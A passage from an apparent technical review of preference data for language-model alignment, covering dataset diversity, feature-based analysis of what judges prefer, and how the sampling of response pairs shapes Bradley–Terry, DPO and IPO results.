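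The comparison between the two Llama datasets is the most informative because they share the same prompts, response model and judge. The judge may misread some responses, but it applies the same standard to both datasets. PRISM's original responses came from 2023 models limited to 50 words, so their poorer results may have causes besides a lack of diversity.

The experiment shows what can be learned from a dataset when the judge cares about only one value. Human judges also care about clarity, accuracy and many other things, so their labels would carry a weaker signal about traditional values even with the diverse candidates. The researchers acknowledge that they have narrower evidence for the remedy than for the problem, because they tested the remedy on only the two dimensions. Diverse responses also cannot make up for missing topics. For Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons,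 the team told the model writing the preset prompts to avoid politics and human rights, although annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts.

### Finding the differences without choosing them in advance

To count traditional responses, someone must decide beforehand that traditional values matter. The method of Movva and colleagues instead looks for any differences between the responses themselves. An embedding model first turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting the second response's list from the first's gives a list of numbers that describes how the two differ, but people can't interpret it.

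The difference between two responses can be made readable with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. For each dataset, Movva and colleagues trained one with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of it and negative when the second does.

To name each feature, the researchers gave a language model five pairs with high values for that feature and asked it to describe what distinguished the responses, in a phrase such as "uses emojis". Another model then read up to 300 new pairs and judged which response in each pair fitted the description better. The researchers kept a description only if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature's values, after correcting for testing many features at once.

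Only the last step uses the judges' labels. It fits a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z* is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Including ℓ keeps a feature from appearing to be preferred merely because it occurs in longer answers. A positive β means responses with more of the feature tend to beat responses of the same length.

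Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's measurable preferences, and the features that predict the labels its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are properties of the responses, so developers can list them before any judge has seen a pair. Expressed preferences are always a subset of measurable preferences. If an attribute is not among the expressed preferences, either the judges were indifferent to it or the responses never differed on it, and checking the list of measurable preferences helps developers tell which.

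A feature that varied may still be absent from that list, because an autoencoder with only 32 features can miss differences that occur in few pairs. Text embeddings are also unlikely to reflect whether an answer is correct, which is one reason Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. On HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, they achieved only 30%, so much of what decided those choices was not among the features.

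### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the datasets Movva and colleagues analyzed, make a natural comparison. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". For one of the three kinds of conversation, called "values guided", the instructions asked participants to talk about something that was important to them or represented their values. Zhang and colleagues gave the annotators of Community Alignment the same instruction, but a single Llama model wrote all the responses, mostly when prompted to represent diverse values.

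The measurable preferences differed greatly between PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, many features concerned whether and how a model engaged with the question. Giving an informative answer of several sentences, rather than a refusal or a brief acknowledgment, raised the win rate by 44 points. Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. In Community Alignment, more of the features concerned what the response recommended, such as luxury, spiritual reflection or time management. Promoting traditional, cautious choices that respect authority raised the win rate by 17 points. PRISM's list has no such feature, although its participants may well have had views on the matter.

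Movva and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how the responses were sampled, but several other things differed. PRISM participants were also asked for controversial and unguided conversations, and they raised subjects such as abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, which can prompt one model to refuse and another to answer. PRISM's 50-word limit left little room for distinctive advice. The annotators were different people too, although this matters less for measurable preferences, which do not depend on the labels.

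Zhang and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence that sampling limits the values a dataset can reveal, because it kept the prompts fixed. PRISM also supports this. Different models answered each participant's opening message, and the model the participant rated highest then wrote both candidates for each later turn. Kirk and colleagues found that these later candidates were more alike in style and content than the opening answers, and that participants gave them closer scores. The participants were the same, so the change in sampling is a likely cause of the closer scores, though later turns may also leave less to disagree about.

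The responses in Community Alignment still differed in style, even though they were sampled from one model. Formatting had the largest effect, with prose lowering a response's win rate by 48 points compared with lists. Annotators also disagreed about this more than about any other feature, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

### Features that win in one dataset and lose in another

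The sets of features differ between datasets, so Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features to compare what judges preferred across them. They had a language model mark which response showed more of each feature in 10,000 examples per dataset. Several features raised the win rate in some datasets and lowered it in others. Flippant jokes raised it on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised it on LMArena but lowered it more than any other feature in PRISM. Critical answers that stressed harms did well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.

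Datasets also conflict on safety. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points, whereas LMArena voters penalized refusals. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory labels.

A feature must vary in both datasets to have opposite effects in them, so missing variation cannot explain these reversals. They could reflect real differences in taste, since a joke may suit a Reddit thread but annoy someone who wants advice from an assistant. They could also reflect other qualities that accompany the feature. If jokes on Reddit tend to come from people who know the subject, and jokes in HH-RLHF from a model avoiding the question, the coefficients would have opposite signs even if the judges had identical tastes. Labeling differs too, since a Reddit label records which of two human comments got at least twice as many upvotes,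 whereas a PRISM label comes from one person rating answers to their own question. The regression results are consistent with all of these explanations.

### When relevance passes for a value

The 34-point penalty for emphasizing sustainability in Community Alignment, mentioned earlier, is easy to misread as a dislike of environmentalism. Movva and colleagues doubt that reading because 75% of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning. That is weak evidence on its own, as between a quarter and a half of the annotators in each country of the final dataset gave no political position.

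In one comparison, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The preferred response suggested a classic black tuxedo, and the rejected one said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or thrift shopping. In another, a user wanted help building a first website, and the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Someone who cares a great deal about the climate could also turn down both rejected responses because they don't address the request.

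Other features showed the same pattern. Win rates were 20 points higher for responses that did not emphasize community, 19 points higher for those that did not emphasize technology and 14 points higher for those that avoided an economic framing. It is hard to think of a set of values that opposes all three as well as sustainability, but a dislike of answers that bring in a theme nobody asked about would explain all four results. Answering directly with practical suggestions, instead of turning the request into an ethical or social critique, raised the win rate by 36 points.

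The sampling method probably contributed to the problem. Asking for diverse values in reply to a question about evening wear encourages the model to add a value to an answer that doesn't need one. The candidates then vary in values, as intended, but those that stress a value also tend to be less relevant, and the regression does not control for relevance. Relevance may not be the whole explanation, though. Annotators' values also seem to have played some part, since the effect of sustainability differed significantly with their politics and country.

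The distinction matters for training because a reward model may learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who ask how to reduce their emissions. A fairer test would use prompts where the environment matters and pair two answers that both address the request. For example, if a user asks how to heat a house, one answer could recommend a heat pump for its lower emissions and the other a gas boiler for its lower purchase price.

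Two recent projects select candidates partly for relevance. *CommunityBench* (2026) draws its options from Reddit comments, favoring those close in meaning to the request but far from the comments already selected. It also requires a mix of sentiment and popularity, and rejects near-duplicates. This is a form of negatively correlated selection from text that people wrote, though comments that differ in sentiment may not differ in values.

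*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) starts from an explicit criterion and generates prompts where meeting it should naturally affect the quality of an answer. Judges score every response with and without seeing the criterion. One check then tests whether the criterion matters for the prompt, and a second tests whether it explains which response wins a particular pair. Both are necessary because a criterion can matter for a prompt while something else decides the pair. For example, the heating question could pass the first check and still produce a misleading pair if the answer recommending the heat pump were also clearer.

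## What does a fitted reward recover when the mix of pairs changes?

If judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited, the mix of pairs makes no difference to the fitted scores. Suppose three responses have true scores of 3, 2 and 0. The first beats the second in 73% of comparisons, the second beats the third in 88%, and the first beats the third in 95%. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 reproduce all three figures, so they fit best whether the dataset contains equal numbers of each pair or a thousand times more of one pair than of the others. Developers could even leave out comparisons between the first and third responses, since the gaps of 1 and 2 add up to the missing gap of 3.

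The mix starts to matter when no scores can reproduce every figure. As mentioned earlier, training then minimizes an average mismatch in which more frequent pairs count for more, and Pukdee and colleagues give the exact formula. Let *P* be the true chance that a judge prefers *y* to *y*′, and let *q* be how often the pair appears in the data. Training picks the scores *r* that minimize

$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}} q(y,y')\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P(y \succ y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big)$$

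The term after *q* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the true and fitted chances agree and grows as they move apart.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 items. They sampled comparisons from preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model, and from altered preferences that broke it but had the same closest Bradley–Terry model. With about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to that model's scores in both cases. The fitted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that followed the model and 6.6 points for the altered ones. More comparisons bring the scores closer to the best Bradley–Terry fit, but they don't remove the error that remains because the altered preferences break the model.

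### Data that fit the model by construction

A dataset is certain to fit the model exactly if its winners and losers come from independent draws given the prompt. One source supplies the winners with probabilities *p*₊, another supplies the losers with probabilities *p*₋, and neither draw depends on the other. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fitted score is then

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

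If the winners' source produces a certain answer 30% of the time and the losers' source produces it 10% of the time, the answer's score is log 3, or about 1.1. An answer that is more common among losers gets a negative score.

Pairing a strong model with a weak one, as the Olmo 3 team did, comes close to this design. The score then measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one. Replacing the weak model changes the scores even when both fits are exact, because in this design the choice of sources also determines the labels. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) does not assume the Bradley–Terry model but reaches the related conclusion that DPO makes a response more probable where it is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones.

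Independent draws guarantee an exact fit, but they aren't necessary. Data from a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model also fit, even though a very good loser suggests an even better winner. Pukdee and colleagues warn about pairs in which someone edited the loser to produce the winner. The two texts then depend heavily on each other, so the model may be wrong for the data.

### Three responses that no scores can fit

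Disagreement among judges is enough to break the model. Suppose that judges rank three responses, A, B and C, as follows.

| Share of judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |
| 5% | B | A | C |
| 5% | A | C | B |

A beats B in 55% of comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 95%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.2 and a 95% win rate to a gap of 2.9. The gap between A and C should therefore be 3.1, so A should beat C 96% of the time instead of 60%.

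If the dataset contains only two of the three kinds of pair, the model fits it perfectly and the conflict does not show. The model puts A first if it is fitted to A–B and B–C pairs. If it is fitted to A–C and B–C pairs instead, it puts B first and predicts that A would beat B only 7% of the time. Checking the model against more pairs of the same two kinds would not reveal the error in either case.

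With all three pairs in the data, the order depends on average win rates. The link is easiest to see in identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, use its exact solution to study the effect of the pool. If developers draw both responses in each pair independently from a pool in which response *y*′ has share μ(*y*′), the trained model's probabilities are

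$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{W(y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad W(y) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\, P(y \succ y')$$

Here π_ref is the starting model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to it. *W* is the response's average win rate against the pool, counting a comparison with itself as one-half. If the responses have equal shares of the pool, A's average is (0.5 + 0.55 + 0.60)/3 = 0.550 and B's is (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.95)/3 = 0.633. If the starting model also gives each response a probability of one-third and β is 0.1, the trained model produces B 68% of the time and A 29%.

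A does 5 points better than B when the opponent is A or B, but 35 points worse when the opponent is C. If C's share of the pool is *c*, A comes first only when 0.05(1 − *c*) is greater than 0.35*c*, so C must make up less than 12.5% of the pool. When C's share is 5%, the same training produces A 56% of the time and B 41%.

The Bradley–Terry fit switches at the same 12.5%. The table shows both methods for three pools in which A and B have equal shares.

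| Share of C | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Fitted chance that A beats B | Fitted chance that A beats C | Fitted chance that B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.529 | 0.499 | 53% | 79% | 76% |
| 33% | 0.550 | 0.633 | 41% | 74% | 81% |
| 60% | 0.570 | 0.760 | 27% | 69% | 86% |
| True chance | | | 55% | 60% | 95% |

When C is rare, most pairs compare A with B, and the model gets that pair nearly right by fitting the others less well. When C is common, the model fits the pairs with C better but gets the preference between A and B badly wrong.

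C loses to both other responses and cannot come first, but its share of the pool determines whether A or B does. A developer who filters out poor responses, or adds responses from a weak model, can therefore reverse the order of the two best ones even though the judges stay the same. Ranking either A or B first is defensible, since a majority prefers A to each alternative, but 40% of judges put A last and only 5% put B last. It is hard to justify letting the number of poor responses in the pool decide between them.

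### Borda count and judges who differ in unrecorded ways

Jean-Charles de Borda's voting rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. The judges in the example give A an average of 1.15 points, B 1.40 and C 0.45, so B wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by these points when developers choose pairs uniformly at random and have unlimited data.

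The reason is that the best fit has to match each response's average win rate:

$$\sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,P(y \succ y') \;=\; \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

The right-hand side rises with the response's own score, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume every response has the same share of the pool. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to unequal shares and to DPO.

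Both versions depend on how developers form the pairs. If the data contain only A–B and B–C pairs in equal numbers, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 55%, but A gets the higher score because it wins most of its comparisons with B. Pairing the best response in a pool with the worst also breaks the condition, so average win rates may not predict the order of the fitted scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the theorem to any case of "hidden context", their term for information that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model. This can be the identity of the judge or the purpose of the judgment, as in HH-RLHF, where one part of the dataset rewards helpfulness and the other harmlessness. It can also be the day of the week, if a single judge's standards change with it. In their main illustration, a college-admissions chatbot learns from a mostly wealthy group of users that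 people would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Because the reward model has no data on which users gave which feedback, the chatbot also mentions the grants less often to the students who need them.

The combined choices of several judges can violate the model even if each judge follows it perfectly. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups of judges give three responses these scores.

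| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The first two responses have equal shares of the pool. When the third makes up 2% of it, DPO prefers the second response, which also has the highest average score. When the third makes up 4%, DPO prefers the first. Such a small change can reverse the preference because the second response beats the first only 50.2% of the time.

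The amount of label noise also matters in this example. With equal shares, DPO ranks the first response higher. If both groups keep the same opinions of the responses but choose less consistently, so that a given difference in score has half as much effect on their choices, DPO ranks the second higher.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same behavior in real opinions. They used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans rated how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). From the answers of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party, they estimated how much each group valued the four options, and then calculated average win rates. When the options had equal shares, C had the highest average win rate, although it was only the second or third choice of each group and D had the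 highest average valuation. A moderate change in the shares put a different option on top. These comparisons were calculated from the estimated valuations, because nobody in the survey chose between pairs of answers.

Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that reward learning respects majorities when a single judge labels each comparison, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). This seems to point the other way, but with only one vote, the majority is that judge's opinion, which can differ from the population's majority. In the A, B, C example, 45% of judges would say that B is better than A.

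### When sampling cannot change the order

Chen and colleagues asked how much the pool can change the order that IPO learns in a single round of training. They first show that, whatever shares the developers choose in advance, there are some preferences for which a response that beats every other one head to head does not come first. (Their work on repeated retraining on a model's own responses is discussed below, under uniformly good responses.)

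The right pool depends on the preferences. Chen and colleagues prove that for any preferences with such a winner, some pool puts it first, and they construct that pool by giving larger shares to better responses. In the A, B, C example, any pool with less than 12.5% of C works. But developers would need to know roughly which responses judges prefer before collecting the preferences. The researchers suggest estimating this from earlier comparisons and leave the method to future work.

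For any number of responses above two, Chen and colleagues construct preferences with a consistent order from best to worst in which the choice of pool can put the best response in any position except last. It can't come last because it beats every rival more than half the time, so its average win rate is above one-half, while the average over the whole pool is exactly one-half. For some preferences with a consistent order, no pool containing every response reproduces that order in full.

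For one class of preferences, sampling cannot change the order at all. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if, whenever *i* ranks above *j* and *j* ranks above *k*,

$$P(i \succ k) \;\ge\; \max\{P(i \succ j),\; P(j \succ k)\}$$

Under this condition, the higher-ranked of any two responses must beat the lower-ranked one at least as often as it beats any response ranked between them, and at least as often as that middle response beats the lower-ranked one. The higher-ranked response then does at least as well as the lower-ranked one against every opponent, so its average win rate is at least as high in every pool. The A, B, C example violates the condition because A beats C only 60% of the time while B beats C 95% of the time. If A beat C at least 95% of the time, A would come first in every pool.

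All Bradley–Terry preferences are strongly transitive, but so are some preferences that the model can't fit exactly. For example, A might beat B 55% of the time while A and B each beat C 95% of the time. A developer who only needs the correct order can therefore tolerate some departures from the model.

The size of the learned gaps can still change. For example, judges might follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2 and 1 for two good responses and −4 for a poor one. The better of the two good responses then has an average win rate 21 percentage points above the other's if the poor response makes up 10% of the pool, but only 3 points above if it makes up 90%, because both good responses nearly always beat the poor one. IPO uses these averages directly, so it would separate the two good responses about eight times more strongly in the first pool. With unlimited data and enough flexibility,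 a Bradley–Terry fit or DPO would recover a gap of 1 from both pools. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under a further condition on the win rates, IPO learns wider gaps between responses when the pool has relatively more of the better ones.

An order that stays the same in every pool may also differ from the order of average valuations. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one-third of users value long summaries at 4 points, one-third value short ones at 4, and everyone values medium ones at 1. All other valuations are zero. The medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, and the long and short ones tie. These preferences are strongly transitive, so the medium summary comes first in every pool, even though its average valuation is 1 and the others average 1.33 each.

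### Near-duplicate responses

If a model keeps writing nearly the same answer, that answer takes up a large share of the pool, and every other response's score depends heavily on how it compares with that answer. Suppose B ranks first in a pool that contains one copy each of A, B and C, and someone adds six more copies of B. C's share falls from one-third to one-ninth, and A overtakes B because B gains less from comparisons with its own copies than it did from comparisons with C.

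*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that standard reward fitting has this weakness. Under the paper's definition, a method is robust if the change in every fitted score shrinks to zero as an added response gets closer to an existing one. The standard fit fails this test even when the data give the true win rate for every pair.

Their remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble others. It represents each response as a point in a space of possible responses. A response's weight is the fraction of that space closer to it than to any other response in the pool, and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In an example on a unit square, responses at three corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third response is added, the near-copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the third response drops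 to 0.025, while the other two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The fitted scores then rank responses by a weighted average win rate that hardly changes when near-copies are added.

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of judge, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward in the original data, but gave art the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted method, the average reward for each topic changed little. The researchers designed this case to show the problem, and acknowledge that ordinary answers to the prompt may not divide so neatly into topics. They did not measure how often near-duplicates distort real datasets.

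The weighted method also replaces one choice of pool with another, because it gives every region of the space equal weight, whether or not users would ever want a response from it. If C and similar poor responses occupy half the space, they get half the weight even if a good model rarely writes them. The proof also requires that judges value nearby responses almost equally. That may hold when one adjective replaces another, but changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong while barely moving it in the space.

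### How much average satisfaction can be lost?

Reversing the order of two responses matters little if people value them about equally. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore measure the loss by how much users value the responses they get. They define distortion as the highest average valuation any allowed model could achieve, divided by the average the trained model achieves. A distortion of 1 means the trained model does as well as the best allowed model, and 2 means it achieves half the highest possible average.

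They assume that each user values responses between 0 and 1 and chooses between them according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A constant κ sets how closely choices follow valuations, so that a user prefers *x* to *y* with probability σ(κ(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))). If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

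even with unlimited users. At κ = 5, where a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of cases, this limit is 2.5. The loss arises because comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel. A small minority might love a response that the majority finds slightly worse than the rest. The researchers balance the groups so that every response wins exactly half its comparisons, which makes the minority's favorite impossible to identify even though its average value is much higher.

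If training can move the model any distance from its starting point, fitting a reward and maximizing it has a distortion of at most the square of this limit, which is 6.4 at κ = 5, whatever the shares in the pool. In practice, developers keep the model close to its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues show that the worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with κ.

The proof uses the same mechanism as the A, B, C example. The pool consists almost entirely of an excellent response, but the starting model almost never writes it, and training can't move the model far enough to write it often. Training can therefore only shift the model between two other responses, which judges have compared almost exclusively with the excellent one. Suppose κ is 10 and a typical user values these two at 0.1 and 0, but two users in 10,000 value them at 0 and 1. Both responses nearly always lose to the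 excellent one, but the second loses slightly less often because a few users value it highly. It therefore gets the higher reward, even though the first has about 500 times its average value and would win 73% of direct comparisons.

With these numbers, the order of the other two responses reverses only if the excellent response makes up more than 99.99% of the pool. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the pool and the starting model. In a representative case with bounded rewards, they find that distortion is roughly proportional to κ*B*, where *B* is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the pool and the starting model. If no response is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, *B* is about 3. When the pool comes from the starting model,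 distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

These bounds assume that developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can be unlimited without this independence, even at a fixed κ. They raise this concern about LMArena, which ranks models by a Bradley–Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. They prove that the ranking could in principle be badly wrong, but they do not estimate how wrong it is.

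Nash learning from human feedback avoids this dependence on the pool. It looks for a mix of responses that no other allowed mix beats on average in direct comparisons. In the A, B, C example, it would choose A in any pool if every pair had enough comparisons to estimate its win rate and the model were free to move far enough. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion matches the limit above for every distribution of pairs. It can still do badly for some users, because the guarantee covers only the population's average.

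*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends that guarantee to groups of users, which may overlap. The method trains one model that may respond differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion limit, measured against the best single mix of responses for that group. If a group's members share a favorite response that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

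In Brodkey and colleagues' analysis, the choice of pairs affects how much data the method needs but not the limit it reaches. Their passive version draws pairs uniformly at random, while their active version takes one response from the current model and the other at random from the remaining candidates. With *m* candidates, the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given accuracy is proportional to *m*(*m* − 1)/2 for the passive version and *m* − 1 for the active one, so with 12 candidates the factors are 66 and 11.

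### When a single consistent judge is enough

The problems with Borda count, near-duplicates and distortion all arise only when judgments differ for reasons that aren't in the model's inputs. If everyone shared the same valuations and followed the Bradley–Terry model, a sufficiently flexible model fitted to unlimited data would recover the true scores from any pool. The order reversals in Chen and colleagues' work occur only when win rates aren't strongly transitive. Such win rates can come from disagreement between people or from one person judging different pairs by different criteria.

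A model that is too simple for the data can fail even without any disagreement or inconsistency. In the earlier example, a single weight for length failed because extra length helps short answers and harms long ones. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO can fail in the same way, even with unlimited data from one judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

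In their example, the judge gives three responses scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the language model starts with an equal probability for each. The model has only one adjustable parameter. Moving it one way makes the middle response the most probable and the best one the least probable. Moving it the other way does the reverse. If most pairs compare the middle response with the worst, DPO makes the middle response more probable because the judge prefers it to the worst one. This also makes the best response the least probable, and the average score falls below its starting value. With equal numbers of all three pairs, the parameter moves the other way, which makes the best response the most probable and the middle one the least probable.

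Real language models have billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so they can't adjust the probability of each response independently either. How much this matters in practice is harder to establish. Gopalan and colleagues developed a version of DPO with extra variables that absorb some of the mismatch, and it matched held-out human preferences better than standard DPO. That suggests the problem also occurs outside toy examples, although the extra variables could help for other reasons.

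A separate reward model can have the same problem, because the reward that best fits the starting model's responses may not best fit those the model writes later in training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this by periodically refitting the reward model on the original pairs, with more weight on those the current model would be likely to produce. This changes the effective mix of pairs without new labels, and it improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. The method requires knowing how likely the starting model was to write each response, which developers often don't know when the responses come from several sources. It also can't give weight to kinds of responses that are missing from the original pairs.

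## Do judges change their trade-offs when the range of responses changes?

The mechanisms described so far can operate even when every judge's attribute weights stay fixed. There may also be a range effect, in which the weights change with the range of responses. A judge might give up four units of formatting for one of accuracy in one pool but only three in another.

The cleanest test is to show different people the same two options alongside different sets of other options. If judges give each attribute a fixed weight, their choice between the two does not depend on how widely the other options vary. Win rates across a whole pool can't provide this test, because how often an attribute decides a comparison changes with its spread, even when the weights stay the same.

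### Position in the range and position in the ranking

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people judge an amount by its place among the amounts around it. Range-frequency theory combines two kinds of place:

$$J(x) = c\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} + (1-c)\,\frac{\text{rank}(x) - 1}{N - 1}$$

The first fraction is how far *x* lies along the range, and the second is the share of the other *N* − 1 items that *x* exceeds. The constant *c*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the range counts compared with the ranking. Suppose a judge rates answers by their number of correct facts, and *c* is 0.5. The table shows how large the difference between 6 and 9 correct facts appears to the judge in three pools with the same average.

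| Correct facts per answer | Share of the range between 6 and 9 | Share of the ranking between 6 and 9 | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0, 6, 9, 15 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0, 6, 7, 8, 9, 15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A three-fact advantage seems smaller to a judge when the range of responses is wider, and larger again when other answers fall in between. If the judge then adds up these impressions across attributes, better formatting can more easily make up for three missing facts in the pool with the wider range than in the narrower one.

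Most economic models use the range and ignore the ranking. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, tested this simplification by adding an option within the range of the existing options. If weights depended only on the range, the new option would not have changed them, yet people chose the target option less often relative to its rival. The weights may therefore depend on more than the range.

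### Two theories with opposite predictions

Two economic theories use the same formula but disagree about whether a wider range raises or lowers an attribute's weight. Both say that people choose the option with the highest value of

$$V(y \mid C) = \sum_k w(\Delta_k)\,u_k(y), \qquad \Delta_k = \max_{y' \in C} u_k(y') - \min_{y' \in C} u_k(y')$$

Here *u*ₖ(*y*) is what attribute *k* of response *y* is worth to the judge when nothing distorts the comparison, *C* is the set of responses the judge compares, and Δₖ is the range of *u*ₖ across *C*. Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (2013), assume that the weight *w* rises with the range, because large differences attract attention. Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, in *A Model of Relative Thinking* (2019), assume that it falls, because a fixed difference seems smaller next to a large one. They also assume that *w*(Δ)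 × Δ still rises, so when two responses differ by the whole range, a larger difference still counts for more.

Suppose one of two responses to a prompt leads by 2 points on accuracy and the other leads by 2 points on formatting. A judge who gives both attributes the same fixed weight is indifferent. Now suppose each attribute's weight depends on Δ, the range of its scores, which is determined by other responses in the set. For illustration, let the weight be 1 + 0.1Δ under focusing and 0.5 + 0.5/(Δ + 1) under relative thinking. The second formula is a special case of one that Bushong and colleagues suggest.

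| Range of accuracy | Range of formatting | Focusing: accuracy lead against formatting lead | Relative thinking: accuracy lead against formatting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3.6 against 2.4 | 1.11 against 1.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.4 against 3.6 | 1.33 against 1.11 |

When accuracy varies widely, the focusing judge prefers the more accurate response and the relative thinker prefers the better-formatted one. With these values as Bradley–Terry scores, the more accurate response wins 77% of the time under focusing and 44% under relative thinking. When formatting varies widely instead, it wins 23% of the time under focusing and 56% under relative thinking.

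The theories' predictions differ less across a whole pool, because in all of them accuracy becomes more decisive as its range grows. If the range grows from 2 points to 8, a difference that spans the range counts for 4 times as much with fixed weights, 6 times as much under focusing and 3.3 times as much under relative thinking.

If the judge compares only two responses and they differ on only two attributes, the weighting in either theory leaves the verdict unchanged. Each response leads on one attribute by that attribute's full range, and the larger lead remains larger after weighting. Kőszegi and Szeidl prove this for focusing, and it follows for relative thinking from the assumption about *w*(Δ) × Δ.

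With three attributes, the theories can make different predictions even when only two responses are compared. Suppose one response leads by 5 points on accuracy, and the other leads by 2 on tone and 3 on formatting. With the same illustrative weights, focusing favors the more accurate response, 7.5 to 6.3, while relative thinking favors the other, 3.2 to 2.9. Kőszegi and Szeidl call the first pattern a bias toward concentration. In their example, a shopper can pay $899 for a laptop now or $39 a month for 24 months. The installments total $936, but the shopper may still choose them because the single large payment attracts so much attention.

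Real preference pairs usually differ on more than two attributes, so the effect either theory describes could influence verdicts even without other responses around the pair. It is less clear which responses belong in *C* when a judge has already seen many others. Kőszegi and Szeidl allow *C* to differ from the options on offer, and Bushong and colleagues include options that people expected but did not get.

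### Ratings and choices in the laboratory

Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, reviews early experiments on whether the range alters trade-offs, which gave conflicting results. In 1991, Jane Beattie and Baron had people rate items that varied on two attributes, then worked out how much of one attribute made up for a change in the other. The range made no difference for several pairs of attributes, but it did for some attributes whose numbers had no clear link to people's goals. Exam grades are one example, because the value of ten extra points depends on how everyone else did.

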